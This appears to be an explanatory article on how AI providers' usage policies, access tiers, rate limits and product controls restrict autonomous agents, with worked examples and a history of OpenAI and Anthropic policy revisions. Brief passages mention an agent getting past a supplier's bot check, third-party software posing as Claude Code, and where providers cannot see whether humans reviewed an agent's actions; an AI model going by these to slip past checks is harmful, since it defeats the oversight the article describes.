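# AI providers' terms of service and access tiers as limits on autonomous use

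## How a provider's terms and access tiers sit between a model and an agent

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use terms of service and access tiers to decide who may use their models, for what and how much. The terms are part of the company's contract with each customer. Each account's access tier determines which models and features the customer can use, and in what quantities. Both strongly affect autonomous use, in which software carries out a model's outputs as actions without a person approving each one.

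Most customers use a model through the provider's own apps or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. They never hold a copy of the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. These three companies' terms therefore apply to a large share of the agents in use, including many that other companies sell.

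### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person choosing each step. People define agents differently. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word assume everyone shares their definition. He commends Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic for separating agents from workflows. In a workflow, programmers fix the pattern of model calls in advance, whereas in an agent the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Staufer and colleagues wanted criteria they could check for their index, so a system had to make at least three tool calls by itself, accept a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer and adapt to new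 tasks.

Take a small firm that wants an agent to look after its office supplies. The agent reads the firm's inbox, browses suppliers' websites and buys what has run out. The firm's programmer writes three tools, which are ordinary functions: one fetches email, one opens a web page and one places an order. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop that joins such tools to a model, and for the firm it runs like this:

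1. The firm's software sends the provider an instruction ("reorder whatever is running low") and a description of each tool.
2. The model returns a structured request to use a tool, for example to fetch unread email.
3. The firm's software runs the tool.
4. The software sends the provider everything so far, plus the tool's result.
5. The model returns its next tool request, and the cycle repeats until it returns a final message instead.

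Engineers call the software that runs this cycle the scaffold, or harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent. One instruction from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and after each call the scaffold queries the model again with the longer history.

The provider's control comes from this repetition. The agent cannot take its next step until the provider's servers answer, so the provider can inspect, delay or refuse any step. It also receives the emails the agent has read and the pages it has opened, because they are part of the history. The provider has a much harder time seeing what happens between requests. Anthropic receives the description of a customer's tool and the result the customer sends back, but never the code that runs the tool. A provider could block the model's request to place an order before it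 leaves the provider's servers. Once the request has left, the firm's software determines what happens, and the provider does not know whether somebody at the firm looked at the order first unless the software reports it.

Providers have more control over the tools they run themselves. Anthropic, for instance, runs web search in a loop on its own servers and caps the number of rounds. When the loop reaches the cap, it pauses, and the customer's software has to send the conversation back before the work continues.

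The remaining part of an agent is its permissions, which determine what the scaffold will carry out. Bolin explains that the scaffold in Codex gives the model written instructions on which folders it can write to and when to ask the user before running a command. Codex runs its own command tool inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. Tools the user adds run outside that sandbox and need their own protections.

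The written message is a rule that a model can fail to follow, while the sandbox is a technical barrier that blocks writes to a closed folder whatever the model outputs. Providers also use both kinds of limit on their customers, and their controls are hard to judge largely because it is hard to tell which kind each one is.

### Structured access

AI researchers have commonly published trained models for anyone to download, and debated which parts to withhold when a model looked dangerous. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep such models on their own servers and let people use them remotely and only in certain ways.

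Shevlane's case for this begins with the weakness of withholding information. It can stop people from using a model at all, but it can't limit what they use the model for once they know enough to run it. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so it was useless to anyone without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. A developer also can't recall a file once others have copied it.

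With a hosted model, the developer can vet users, permit some purposes and forbid others, watch for violations, cap the number of queries and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane calls these measures use controls. Some are built into the software, such as a filter on outputs. Others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis can turn away customers who plan to use it that way, without removing medicine from the training data. All use controls depend on a second set of controls that stop users from modifying or copying the model, so they largely fail for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

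An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API only to approved users. OpenAI classed proposed uses as generally safe, disallowed or to be judged case by case. Shevlane left contracts and licences aside but added that developers could use them alongside the technical methods, as providers now do.

### The five layers

A provider's limits on agents fall into five layers: contract terms, account eligibility, quantity limits, access to particular models and features, and limits inside the provider's own products. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how developers could restrict a model after release, has a similar scheme, with restrictions on users, frequency, capabilities and use cases, and shutdown as the last resort. The small firm encounters all five layers if it tries both building its own agent and using a ready-made one.

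The contract terms that come with an account include a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forb
id customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as employment or credit without human review. Ordering printer paper is not high-stakes, but letting the same agent reject job applicants who write to the inbox on its own would break the policy. The contract does not stop the software from sending the rejections, and OpenAI can withdraw access or impose some other penalty only afterwards. But a contract can cover things that barriers on the provider's servers cannot, such as whether a manager actually read the applications. It also assigns responsibility. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its personal agents, called Dots, responsible for overseeing them and for whatever the agents buy.

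Account eligibility concerns who the customer is. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports API access and warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use the service from anywhere else, though a firm that disguised its location might go unnoticed for a while. Verification is closer to a true barrier. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require business records, a physical government identity document or both before it opens certain products, features or models. If the firm's owner fails the check, the firm keeps its existing access but cannot get the restricted feature. Verification does not limit what the agent does once the owner has passed.

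Quantity limits are barriers of a simple kind. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens (pieces of text) that an account may use in a given time, and when the firm's agent exceeds it, OpenAI returns an error with the code 429 in place of an answer. The agent waits or stops. Tokens run out faster for agents than a newcomer might expect, because the scaffold keeps sending the history again. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. The hundredth step sends 100,000 tokens, and the hundred steps together send

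1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens,

although only 100,000 of them are new. In the lowest paid tier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits of 5,000 requests and 1,000,000 tokens a minute for that model. The run would take roughly five minutes at best, while using a tiny fraction of the permitted requests. (Many scaffolds, Codex among them, summarise a long history to shorten it.)

A rate limit can determine whether agents are practical. In a plausible hypothetical case in *Deployment Corrections*, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts. Agents that used to stall several minutes into each hour become usable and spread widely, and some users turn them to political destabilisation and the theft of trade secrets. The company responds by restoring the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers with safety-critical uses. Rate limits are a blunt control because they count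 harmless and harmful actions alike, such as ordering printer paper and sending a fraudulent email. Customers can also, in effect, buy higher limits. OpenAI automatically moves an organisation to a higher tier as its purchases of credit grow, and the top tier for GPT-6 Astra allows 40,000,000 tokens a minute.

Providers limit which models and features an account can use separately from how much it can use, even where they call both limits "tiers". OpenAI notes that reaching a usage tier does not grant access to every model. If the firm's software names a model that the account cannot use, the request fails, however the prompt is worded. Withholding a feature is a weaker barrier than withholding a model. GPT-6 Astra comes with a computer-use tool, which lets the model operate a browser or desktop by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A firm without that tool could write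 its own browser tool and connect it through the ordinary loop. The resulting agent would probably be worse, since Anthropic reports that Claude calls the tools it was trained with more reliably than custom equivalents, but it might still be good enough to buy paper.

If the firm uses a finished agent instead of programming its own, the limits inside the provider's product apply. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent pauses for confirmation when needed, and Plus subscribers get 40 messages a month. Only messages that start a task count, so the cap restricts the number of tasks more than their length. Staufer and colleagues record that the agent needs the user's approval at checkout and works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. Because OpenAI runs the scaffold as well as the model, it can block a purchase until the user approves it.

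How solid that barrier is depends on how the provider builds it. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos* quotes a spokesman at the agent's launch as saying that OpenAI had trained it to ask before purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking. Training makes an unapproved purchase unlikely, but only code that withholds the payment step until the user clicks makes it impossible, at least within that product. Customers can loosen some limits themselves. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change data require human approval by default, but the agent's author can configure this. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" option for connected apps on some personal accounts. The option is not available to members of managed workspaces and does not override OpenAI's safety protections.

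None of these product limits applies when a developer uses the model through the API. Anthropic offers developers the loop behind Claude Code, its coding agent, as a kit for their own applications, and the developer controls the tools, permissions and cost limits, according to *How the agent loop works*. If the small firm builds its agent that way, the agent will pause before checkout only if the firm's programmer adds that step. Limits also differ between companies' finished products. Perplexity's browser, Comet, carries on without such approval steps once a user has started it, according to Staufer and colleagues.

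Providers also switch between blocking a use in advance and policing it afterwards. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring, which lets an unsuitable application run until OpenAI detects a violation. Anthropic went the opposite way with outside scaffolds that drove automated work through flat-rate Claude subscriptions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that the company added technical safeguards against software that posed as Claude Code. The change cut off the unauthorised scaffolds but also mistakenly triggered automatic bans on some accounts, which Anthropic then began reversing.

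### Three questions about the controls

How far anyone should rely on these layers depends first on how well they hold against people trying to get round them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty ways of governing a model while it is in use, including access control, rate limits and permissions for agents' actions. Fifteen already had some commercial version in production. Ansari then assessed each against twelve kinds of adversary, which combined three levels of capability with four roles, such as end user or deployer. Rate limiting was adequate against two, partly adequate against four, and did not apply to the other six. No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. These are mostly one researcher's judgements, though a second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings. They suggest that a mechanism already in production may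 still be ineffective against some adversaries.

A provider can also change these controls whenever it likes, by rewriting its terms, raising a quota or opening a feature. OpenAI's changelog for its usage policies has fourteen dated entries between February 2021 and October 2026. The firm with the office-supplies agent has to keep up with those changes, and so does anyone who relies on a particular restriction for safety.

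In 2022, Shevlane raised the question of whether law could require what providers now do by choice, partly in answer to the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. Shevlane suggested that governments set standards for who gets access to which capabilities. Existing thresholds for regulating powerful models provide little basis for such a requirement because, as Ansari points out, they are based on the computing power used in training, and none imposes a duty on how a provider serves the model afterwards.

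## Reading a usage policy for what it allows an agent to do

A firm that wants to know what its agent may do has to start with the provider's usage policy. Employment, insurance and workplace law also apply, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its rules as a substitute. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's rules also cover customers who reach its Claude models through another company, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, tells product teams that this includes buying through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. A customer with a negotiated contract should read that too, because OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) leaves express permissions in existing agreements in force.

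The rules in these documents mostly concern particular actions, so a label such as "HR assistant" is not much help in checking an agent against them. The firm does better to list each action the agent can take that changes something in the outside world, and whom the change affects. It can then check each action against the outright bans, the areas in which a person has to review the action, and the exclusions from those areas. The office-supplies agent is quick to check because its only consequential action is ordering paper, which both policies allow without a person's approval.

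### Bans that human approval does not lift

Anthropic and OpenAI both ban fraud, spam, weapons development and breaking into other people's systems, even when a manager closely supervises the agent and approves what it does. An ordinary business is more likely to break a less dramatic rule, such as Anthropic's ban on circumventing the "guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If a stationery supplier's terms rule out automated purchasing and a firm's agent gets past the site's check for bots, the firm has probably broken Anthropic's policy, even if a manager approved the order. OpenAI's usage policies have no equivalent sentence.

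The two companies also treat police work differently. Anthropic bans the use of Claude to make or suggest a decision to investigate, charge or arrest someone, even if an officer approves the decision. However, Anthropic can tailor its restrictions in contracts with governments. OpenAI allows law-enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved, provided that people keep judgement over high-stakes decisions.

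Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of how the bans apply to agents. Customers may not use agents to spam crisis helplines, report people in bulk through abuse forms, farm clicks on social media or use stored credentials to change another person's account without authorisation. A person could do all of these by hand, and an agent mainly makes them easier to do at scale.

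### When a person has to review

Most of the rules that matter to a business agent permit a use only if a person checks it. OpenAI, for example, bans automating high-stakes actions without human review. Anthropic has a longer set of requirements for what it calls High-risk AI Recommendations, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* addresses similar issues in a sentence on automated decisions.

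| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | An automated action that materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests | A recommendation in a high-risk area, such as whether to hire someone | An automated decision with a material detrimental impact on individual rights |
| Areas | Twelve named, as examples | Eleven, each with a list of the acts it covers | Seven named, as examples |
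| What a person must do | "Human review" | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone relies on it, with authority to change it | "Human supervision" |
| Decisions in the person's favour | No exception | No review needed in four circumstances | Outside the rule |

OpenAI's clause covers actions that software carries out. If an agent only ranks job candidates, and a manager then reads the files and decides, the firm has not automated a high-stakes action without review. Anthropic's requirements also cover recommendations, so the firm must have a qualified person review the same ranking and must tell the candidates that it used AI. Anthropic uses "qualified" to mean having the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one for the underlying work.

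None of these clauses specifies how long a review must take. A manager who approves 300 recommended rejections in half an hour spends an average of six seconds on each. OpenAI's wording might allow that. The word "meaningfully" gives Anthropic better grounds to object, but the company would not know how quickly the manager worked unless somebody reported it. Google's "supervision" is probably the loosest requirement of the three, since a manager who samples a few decisions and can step in might satisfy it.

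### An agent that rejects job applicants

An agent that rejects job candidates on its own judgement breaks OpenAI's policy and also Anthropic's, whose employment entry covers screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates. Anthropic's current text applies these requirements to anyone who uses Claude to recommend one of these actions, including through an internal hiring tool. The company's *usage policy update* of August 2025 had confined them to consumer-facing outputs.

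Adding a reviewer solves the problem only if the reviewer sees the cases that need review. Suppose 300 people apply, the agent ranks them and the manager reads only the top 20. On a natural reading of either policy, the agent has rejected the other 280 without review. Anthropic's rules also bar the agent from inviting the top 20 to interview by itself, because advancing a candidate is on the list and none of the four exceptions for favourable decisions concerns employment.

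Anthropic's exclusions allow an agent to carry out a decision that a person has already made, such as sending rejection emails once the manager has chosen. They also allow it to apply a fixed rule that leaves the model no judgement about the individual. If the job requires a forklift licence and the application form has a yes-or-no question about it, the agent can reject everyone who ticked "no". The exclusion no longer applies once the model starts reading CVs to decide whether someone's experience is as good as a licence. OpenAI publishes no comparable list, so a firm using its models would have to argue that the manager who wrote the forklift rule had, in effect, reviewed the resulting rejections. That argument seems reasonable, but nothing in OpenAI's policy guarantees that the company would accept it.

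Some screening methods breach usage policies even with a diligent manager. OpenAI bans evaluating people based on their social behaviour or personal traits, and inferring emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. An agent that scores candidates' enthusiasm from recorded interviews would probably breach both bans. Anthropic also forbids emotion recognition, with the same two exceptions.

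### An agent that approves insurance claims

Anthropic treats deciding an insurance claim as a high-risk recommendation, which normally requires a qualified reviewer. Where the law permits, it waives the review for paying a claim if the decision is wholly favourable to the individual. It does the same for approving coverage of care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify. An agent may therefore pay a $2,000 claim in full by itself, but would need a reviewer to pay only $1,800. It is less clear whether the agent may deduct the excess that the policyholder has agreed to bear, and an insurer would want to ask. The waiver covers only the review, so as written, the policy appears to still require the insurer to tell the claimant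 that it used AI.

The exception makes sense because Anthropic wrote the requirements to protect individuals, and a claimant loses nothing when an insurer pays too readily. It also allows a simple design in which the agent either pays in full or passes the claim to a person. One weakness is that the reviewer sees only claims that the agent did not pay. Knowing this, the reviewer may lean towards refusal before opening the file, even with the authority to change the recommendation.

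OpenAI makes no exception for approved claims. Insurance is one of its sensitive areas, its clause covers both decisions and transactions, and a payment can materially affect someone's interests just as a refusal can. An insurer could argue that a $40 claim for a lost phone charger is not high-stakes, but it could hardly argue that about a $40,000 claim for fire damage. If the insurer moved the agent that complies with Anthropic's policy to an OpenAI model, it would therefore need to add a human step for larger claims, unless OpenAI granted one of the case-by-case exceptions it offers to specific partners. Google's clause is limited to detrimental decisions, so the approvals need no supervision under it.

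### An agent that drives a warehouse robot

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously, and Cornelißen lists these among the new rules. They apply when hardware acts on the model's outputs without human approval and can move through shared space, apply force that could injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems, or run industrial processes in which a fault could cause injury. A robot that carries pallets past warehouse staff moves through shared space. If it also lifts the pallets, it applies force that could injure someone.

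Anthropic requires a qualified person who can observe the robot and stop it at any time. The robot must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce any safety limits, such as those on speed, force or operating area.

To meet the last requirement in Anthropic's rule, a customer has to enforce safety limits outside the model. Suppose the safe speed near people is 1.5 metres a second. If the model sends a command for 3 metres a second, the motor controller has to hold the robot to 1.5. Writing the limit into the model's instructions isn't enough, even though the model would nearly always follow it. Codex's sandbox provides the same sort of technical barrier for files.

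The rule on lost connections matters because a network fault can leave the robot waiting for its next instruction halfway down an aisle with a pallet raised. Cutting the power might not be safe if the lift then drops its load. An exceeded rate limit or a suspended account would leave the robot in much the same position, and a careful designer would handle all three the same way.

These rules permit a great deal of autonomy. The qualified person does not have to approve any movement or, as the rules are written, watch continuously. Anthropic also sets no limit on the number of robots per person. Someone in a control room with camera feeds from twenty robots might satisfy the wording, but they might not notice trouble in time. A firm can also avoid the requirements by having a qualified person review each planned route before the robot follows it. Other exclusions cover equipment that Claude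 monitors without controlling, laboratory automation that handles non-hazardous materials inside enclosed instruments, and household devices whose worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience.

OpenAI's usage policies have no section on machines. The nearest provision is again the one on high-stakes actions, which includes actions that materially affect a person's safety. Warehouses are not among the named areas, but the list is open-ended and includes "product safety components". If the clause covers the robot, a person has to review its actions, and nobody can usefully review every move of a machine that runs all day. If it does not, OpenAI's policies place no particular condition on the robot. An emergency stop and a speed limiter protect a bystander better than a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, so Anthropic's approach is more workable here.

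### Responsibility for what the agent does

If an agent breaks one of these rules, the provider holds its customer responsible. Anthropic makes users answerable for the actions their agents take "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". Cornelißen notes that a firm cannot excuse itself by saying that the agent acted on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate the same policy, so individuals accept it too. OpenAI expects users of its Dots to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and writes. It leaves users to work out how much oversight is appropriate.

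This arrangement is common among coding tools. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 documents that govern nine AI coding tools. Two researchers coded the clauses independently and discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed. All nine providers gave users rights over the output and made them responsible for checking it. The providers differed more on financial liability. Replit and Cursor required users to indemnify them, meaning to cover their losses from certain claims. Anthropic capped its own liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid, whichever was greater. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over outputs, but withdrew it if they had disabled or ignored its safety features.

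Treude objects that such terms treat delegating a task to an agent as if it were using a tool. That was reasonable when a programmer accepted or rejected one suggestion at a time. But an agent may plan, write, test and release a change, and by then the person who started it may know little about anything that went wrong. Treude would prefer separate responsibilities for starting the work, approving the plan, carrying it out and releasing the result. Another problem is practical, since developers may see the terms only when they create an account, and the tools rarely display reminders of what they have agreed to check.

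The study is a close reading of a small sample limited to coding tools, and it predates both companies' November 2026 policies. Anthropic's high-risk rules now partly make the division that Treude wants, since they specify a reviewer who remains responsible for a decision's accuracy and assign the robot's speed limit to an independent controller. Treude also writes that the documents leave enforcement entirely to users and their organisations, without technical mechanisms. That is too strong for providers that block some outputs and suspend accounts, but it is close to the truth for the human-review clauses, because no filter can check compliance with them.

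Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, expected such policies to do little to change what the average individual does, though companies will probably comply because their lawyers dislike risk. If so, the clauses on hiring and insurance, which mostly address organisations, should work better than similar clauses in a consumer's terms for a personal agent.

### Limits on autonomy itself

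One can test whether a policy restricts autonomy itself by comparing the same task with and without a person overseeing it. The office-supplies agent complies with both policies whether the manager approves every order or it runs unattended for a month. The hiring agent is permitted only if a person oversees it. Under Anthropic's rules, the warehouse robot has no special requirements if a qualified person reviews its routes in advance, but otherwise it needs a stop button and independent limits. Neither company's usage policy caps how many steps an agent may take, how long it may run or how many agents may work together, but both restrict autonomy when the task has serious consequences for somebody.

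Anthropic observed in October 2026 that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the previous year. It responded mostly by clarifying existing rules and adding examples, and the physical-action controls were the main addition aimed at autonomy. The usage policies contain little about long unattended runs in general, as opposed to their effects in hiring or medicine, so readers concerned about such runs have to look at quotas and product limits.

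Providers place a few flat restrictions on automation, all of them narrow. Anthropic bans automated account creation. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to automate "stock trading or other investment transactions". It allowed automated decisions in areas such as credit and housing if a human was involved, but made no such exception for trading. That guidance covered only ChatGPT agent, whereas OpenAI's current usage policies apply across its services and list financial activities among the areas that need human review.

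Klyman found some broader restrictions in the policies of 30 developers, collected by April 2024. AI21 Labs barred customers from automatically posting its models' text to any public site where more than 100 people might see it. Four other developers, BigCode, BigScience, Cohere and Databricks, also banned automated posting. These rules applied even to harmless text, so they came closer to restricting autonomy itself than anything in the current OpenAI or Anthropic policies.

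Klyman read the policies line by line and found 127 distinct prohibitions, of which Anthropic's policy contained 69, OpenAI's 46 and that of Together, a smaller developer, only 7. A longer list is not necessarily stricter, since all 30 developers also banned unlawful content in general. xAI's Grok-1 and Microsoft's Phi-2, both downloadable models, came with no acceptable use policy.

Klyman compared policies by the share of the 127 categories on which they agreed, counting a category that both left out as agreement. This makes short policies look alike. Together AI's policy had 7 prohibitions and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, had 6. Even with no prohibitions in common, they would have agreed on 127 − 13 = 114 categories, or about 90%. The low agreement between Anthropic and Meta is better evidence of real disagreement. With 69 and 44 prohibitions,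 their policies could have agreed on as many as 102 categories, or 80%, but they agreed on less than 60%. Amazon's cloud service sold both companies' models alongside those of several other developers, so a customer could change what its agent was allowed to do by choosing a different model.

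## Tracking how usage policies change

Providers also change what they let agents do over time. Anthropic has changed its rules on automated hiring three times since 2023. It first banned the practice, then allowed it with human review, then required review only for consumer-facing outputs, and in November 2026 extended the requirement to internal hiring tools. A firm that built a hiring agent in 2025 and hasn't reread the policy since may now be violating it, even if the software hasn't changed.

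Anyone can reconstruct a history like this from public documents:

1. Take the dates from the provider's changelog or list of versions.
2. Find the full text of each version. OpenAI and Anthropic both link to the previous version from the current one, and other companies' websites sometimes hold copies.
3. Remove menus and other page furniture, then compare the texts clause by clause.
4. For each difference, look for a use that one text allows and the other forbids. If there is one, the change is a change of substance, whatever the provider calls it.

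Databricks, a data company, hosts a printout of the usage policy that OpenAI put into force in October 2025. It lists 13 sensitive areas for human review, while the current policy lists 12 because OpenAI merged law enforcement with national security. OpenAI also corrected a passage that mistakenly held people accountable for "appropriate use". A change in the review rule matters far more. The older rule covered high-stakes "decisions", while the current one covers "actions", including transactions and submissions. Suppose a landlord decides to evict a tenant and an AI agent then files the court papers unchecked. The older rule arguably did not apply, because a person made the decision, but the current one probably does.

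### From approving applications to monitoring them

OpenAI's changelog for its usage policy begins in February 2021, when developers building on GPT-3 needed the company's approval for each application. In the first entry, OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements for uses that it judged case by case, and in June 2022 it reorganised the policy by type of application, with separate requirements for each.

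OpenAI dismantled this system in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but could launch without waiting for an answer, provided they complied with the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration and switched to monitoring. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and case-by-case review probably could not have kept up with the demand that followed.

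The change weakened oversight of agents in one respect. A reviewer could ask a developer who would approve an agent's purchases, but monitoring usually can't show whether anyone approved them. However, a description filed before launch goes out of date as soon as the developer changes the product.

OpenAI brought back advance approval for some customers in November 2026, mainly model-access intermediaries and customers whose uses are as sensitive as police or intelligence work. Intermediaries give third parties direct access to another company's model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives model routers and AI gateways as examples, and reports that approved operators must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards and examine suspected misuse. An app that only uses a model for its own features does not need this approval.

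### OpenAI's revisions since 2023

OpenAI's usage policy changelog has nine entries between February 2021 and November 2022, or about one every eleven weeks. Since then, OpenAI has revised the policy roughly once a year.

| Changelog date | Days since previous entry | OpenAI's description | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2023 | 98 | One set of policies in place of two, with more specific guidance on high-risk industries | More detailed bans in those industries |
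| 10 January 2024 | 329 | "Clearer", with more service-specific guidance | Loosened: the ban on military use disappeared |
| 29 January 2025 | 385 | Clarified prohibitions under applicable laws | Mostly a restatement of legal limits |
| 29 October 2025 | 273 | One universal set of policies for all products and services | Wider scope: the same rules for OpenAI's own agents and for agents built on its API |
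| 21 October 2026 | 357 | Clarified rules on model training, children and high-stakes uses, plus new approval requirements | Mostly tightened: human review for "actions", approval for intermediaries |

The last interval is misleading because OpenAI changed how it dates its entries. The October 2025 entry is dated by when the policy took effect. Databricks' printout from 3 October already shows that entry, 26 days before its listed date. The 2026 entry is dated by publication, and that policy took effect on 20 November. The gap between the two effective dates is 387 days.

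OpenAI's January 2025 revision came four days before the European Union's first bans on certain AI practices took effect, which suggests that OpenAI had those bans in mind.

### What the changelog leaves out

OpenAI's changelog can omit substantive changes to its usage policies. Its entry for the January 2024 revision mentions only greater clarity and more guidance for particular services, but the revision also removed the words "military and warfare" from the list of prohibited uses. It kept a ban on developing or using weapons. The journalist Sam Biddle reported the deletion in The Intercept two days later.

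OpenAI's revision loosened the policy, even if it also made the document clearer. On a plain reading, the old policy barred an army from using an agent to order printer paper, because the customer was military, and the new policy did not. OpenAI later reversed part of this change. By October 2025 it required customers to get its review and approval to use its services for national security or intelligence purposes, and in November 2026 it extended that rule to law enforcement.

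OpenAI's changelog and customer summary have smaller gaps of the same kind for the November 2026 revision, omitting two changes. The first concerns a rule from October 2025, which prohibited providing tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The law firm Baker Donelson told organisations at the time that this rule, like Anthropic's, emphasised human oversight. OpenAI now applies the rule to "building or offering AI tools" that advise others, so its wording no longer covers someone who has an agent draft their own legal claim. The second change is that OpenAI now reserves a general power to exempt partners from some of its restrictions.

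The summary also describes the limits on training other models with OpenAI's outputs as existing restrictions. The October 2025 usage policies contained no such limits, so OpenAI must have copied or moved them from other terms. The rule may therefore be old for customers already bound by those terms, even though it looks like a major new one to someone who tracks only the usage policies.

There is less reason to suspect that OpenAI's changelog omits whole revisions. Printouts of the policy from 3 October and 7 November 2025 have the same wording on high-stakes decisions, so at least that clause did not change unannounced between those dates. The changelog seems reliable for when OpenAI revised the policies, but not for what it changed.

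### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic publishes dated versions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, lists the five in its version history.

| In force from | Days since previous version | What changed for agents | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | – | Ban on automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing | Starting point |
| 6 June 2024 | 265 | Those decisions allowed with human review and disclosure; review also required for insurance claims and automated publishing | Mixed |
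| 26 June 2024 | 20 | Probably little | Probably none |
| 15 September 2025 | 446 | Review requirement confined to consumer-facing outputs; new section on hacking; examples for agents placed in a help article | Loosened, with some guidance in another document |
| 12 November 2026 | 423 | Review requirement extended to anyone making high-risk recommendations; controls on physical actions; automated publishing no longer high-risk | Mostly tightened |

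The archive doesn't go back to the policy's first version. Its oldest version took effect on 15 September 2023, but Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), in force from 6 September, already required users to comply with an Acceptable Use Policy. Thomson Reuters hosts a copy of that oldest version as an exhibit to a contract. The copy is labeled "Version 1.4", so several earlier versions probably existed.

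Anthropic loosened its rules for business agents the most in June 2024. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about people's employability, creditworthiness or eligibility for housing. The June 2024 policy listed CV screening and loan approvals as high-risk uses, which businesses could run if a qualified professional reviewed the decisions and customers knew about the AI. Anthropic's summary of the changes, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, mentions "refinements" and additional requirements for high-risk uses, which a reader would reasonably take for a tightening.

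A company selling CV-screening software had good reason to avoid Claude before June 2024, but afterwards it had written conditions that it could meet. For insurers, the revision added a requirement. The 2023 policy had no specific rule on claims, while the 2024 policy required a professional to review decisions on them. There is some merit to the view that little changed, because a decision that a person reviews is arguably not an automated one, and Anthropic did not allow unreviewed automated decisions under either policy.

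The second June version probably made only minor changes. When Anthropic announced the September 2025 revision, it described the outgoing rules on campaigning and police work, and that description fits the text of 6 June 2024.

Anthropic presented the September 2025 revision largely as a response to agents, but the new restrictions were modest. The section on attacking computers and networks expanded an existing ban that had been listed under privacy. Anthropic put the agent-specific examples in a help article, which it described as supplementary to the policy. It also said it was "clarifying" that its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs. The June 2024 text had expressly covered decisions made about an individual, so a firm using an internal hiring tool could read the clarification as permission to drop its reviewer. The November 2026 policy no longer allowed this.

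In November 2026 Anthropic again called most of its changes clarifications. Besides the controls on machinery, one clear exception is in the paragraph on enforcement, where Rijo found that Anthropic may now act if it "suspects" a violation, whereas it used to act if it "learned" of one. The change matters for agents because a provider often sees behaviour that looks suspicious without knowing what the customer authorised. Rijo also notes that Anthropic added warnings to its list of possible responses. The 2025 text didn't include them, but the 2023 policy did, and Anthropic left them out of the June 2024 version.

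Some changes in 2026 restricted agents, but at least one loosened the rules. Since June 2024, anyone using Claude to generate and automatically publish journalistic content had needed a professional to review it. Rijo reports that this category is no longer on the high-risk list. An agent may therefore run a news site unattended if it follows the remaining rules, including those against disinformation and fake outlets.

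Some rules for agents first appear outside the usage policy. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes a change to Anthropic's consumer terms, effective 18 February 2026, governing how outside agents such as OpenClaw may connect to its models. The current usage policy also forbids services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, a ban absent from the June 2024 text. Someone following only the usage policy could have missed the February change, which probably mattered more to many hobbyists than anything in the November revision.

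### Why automated trackers overcount

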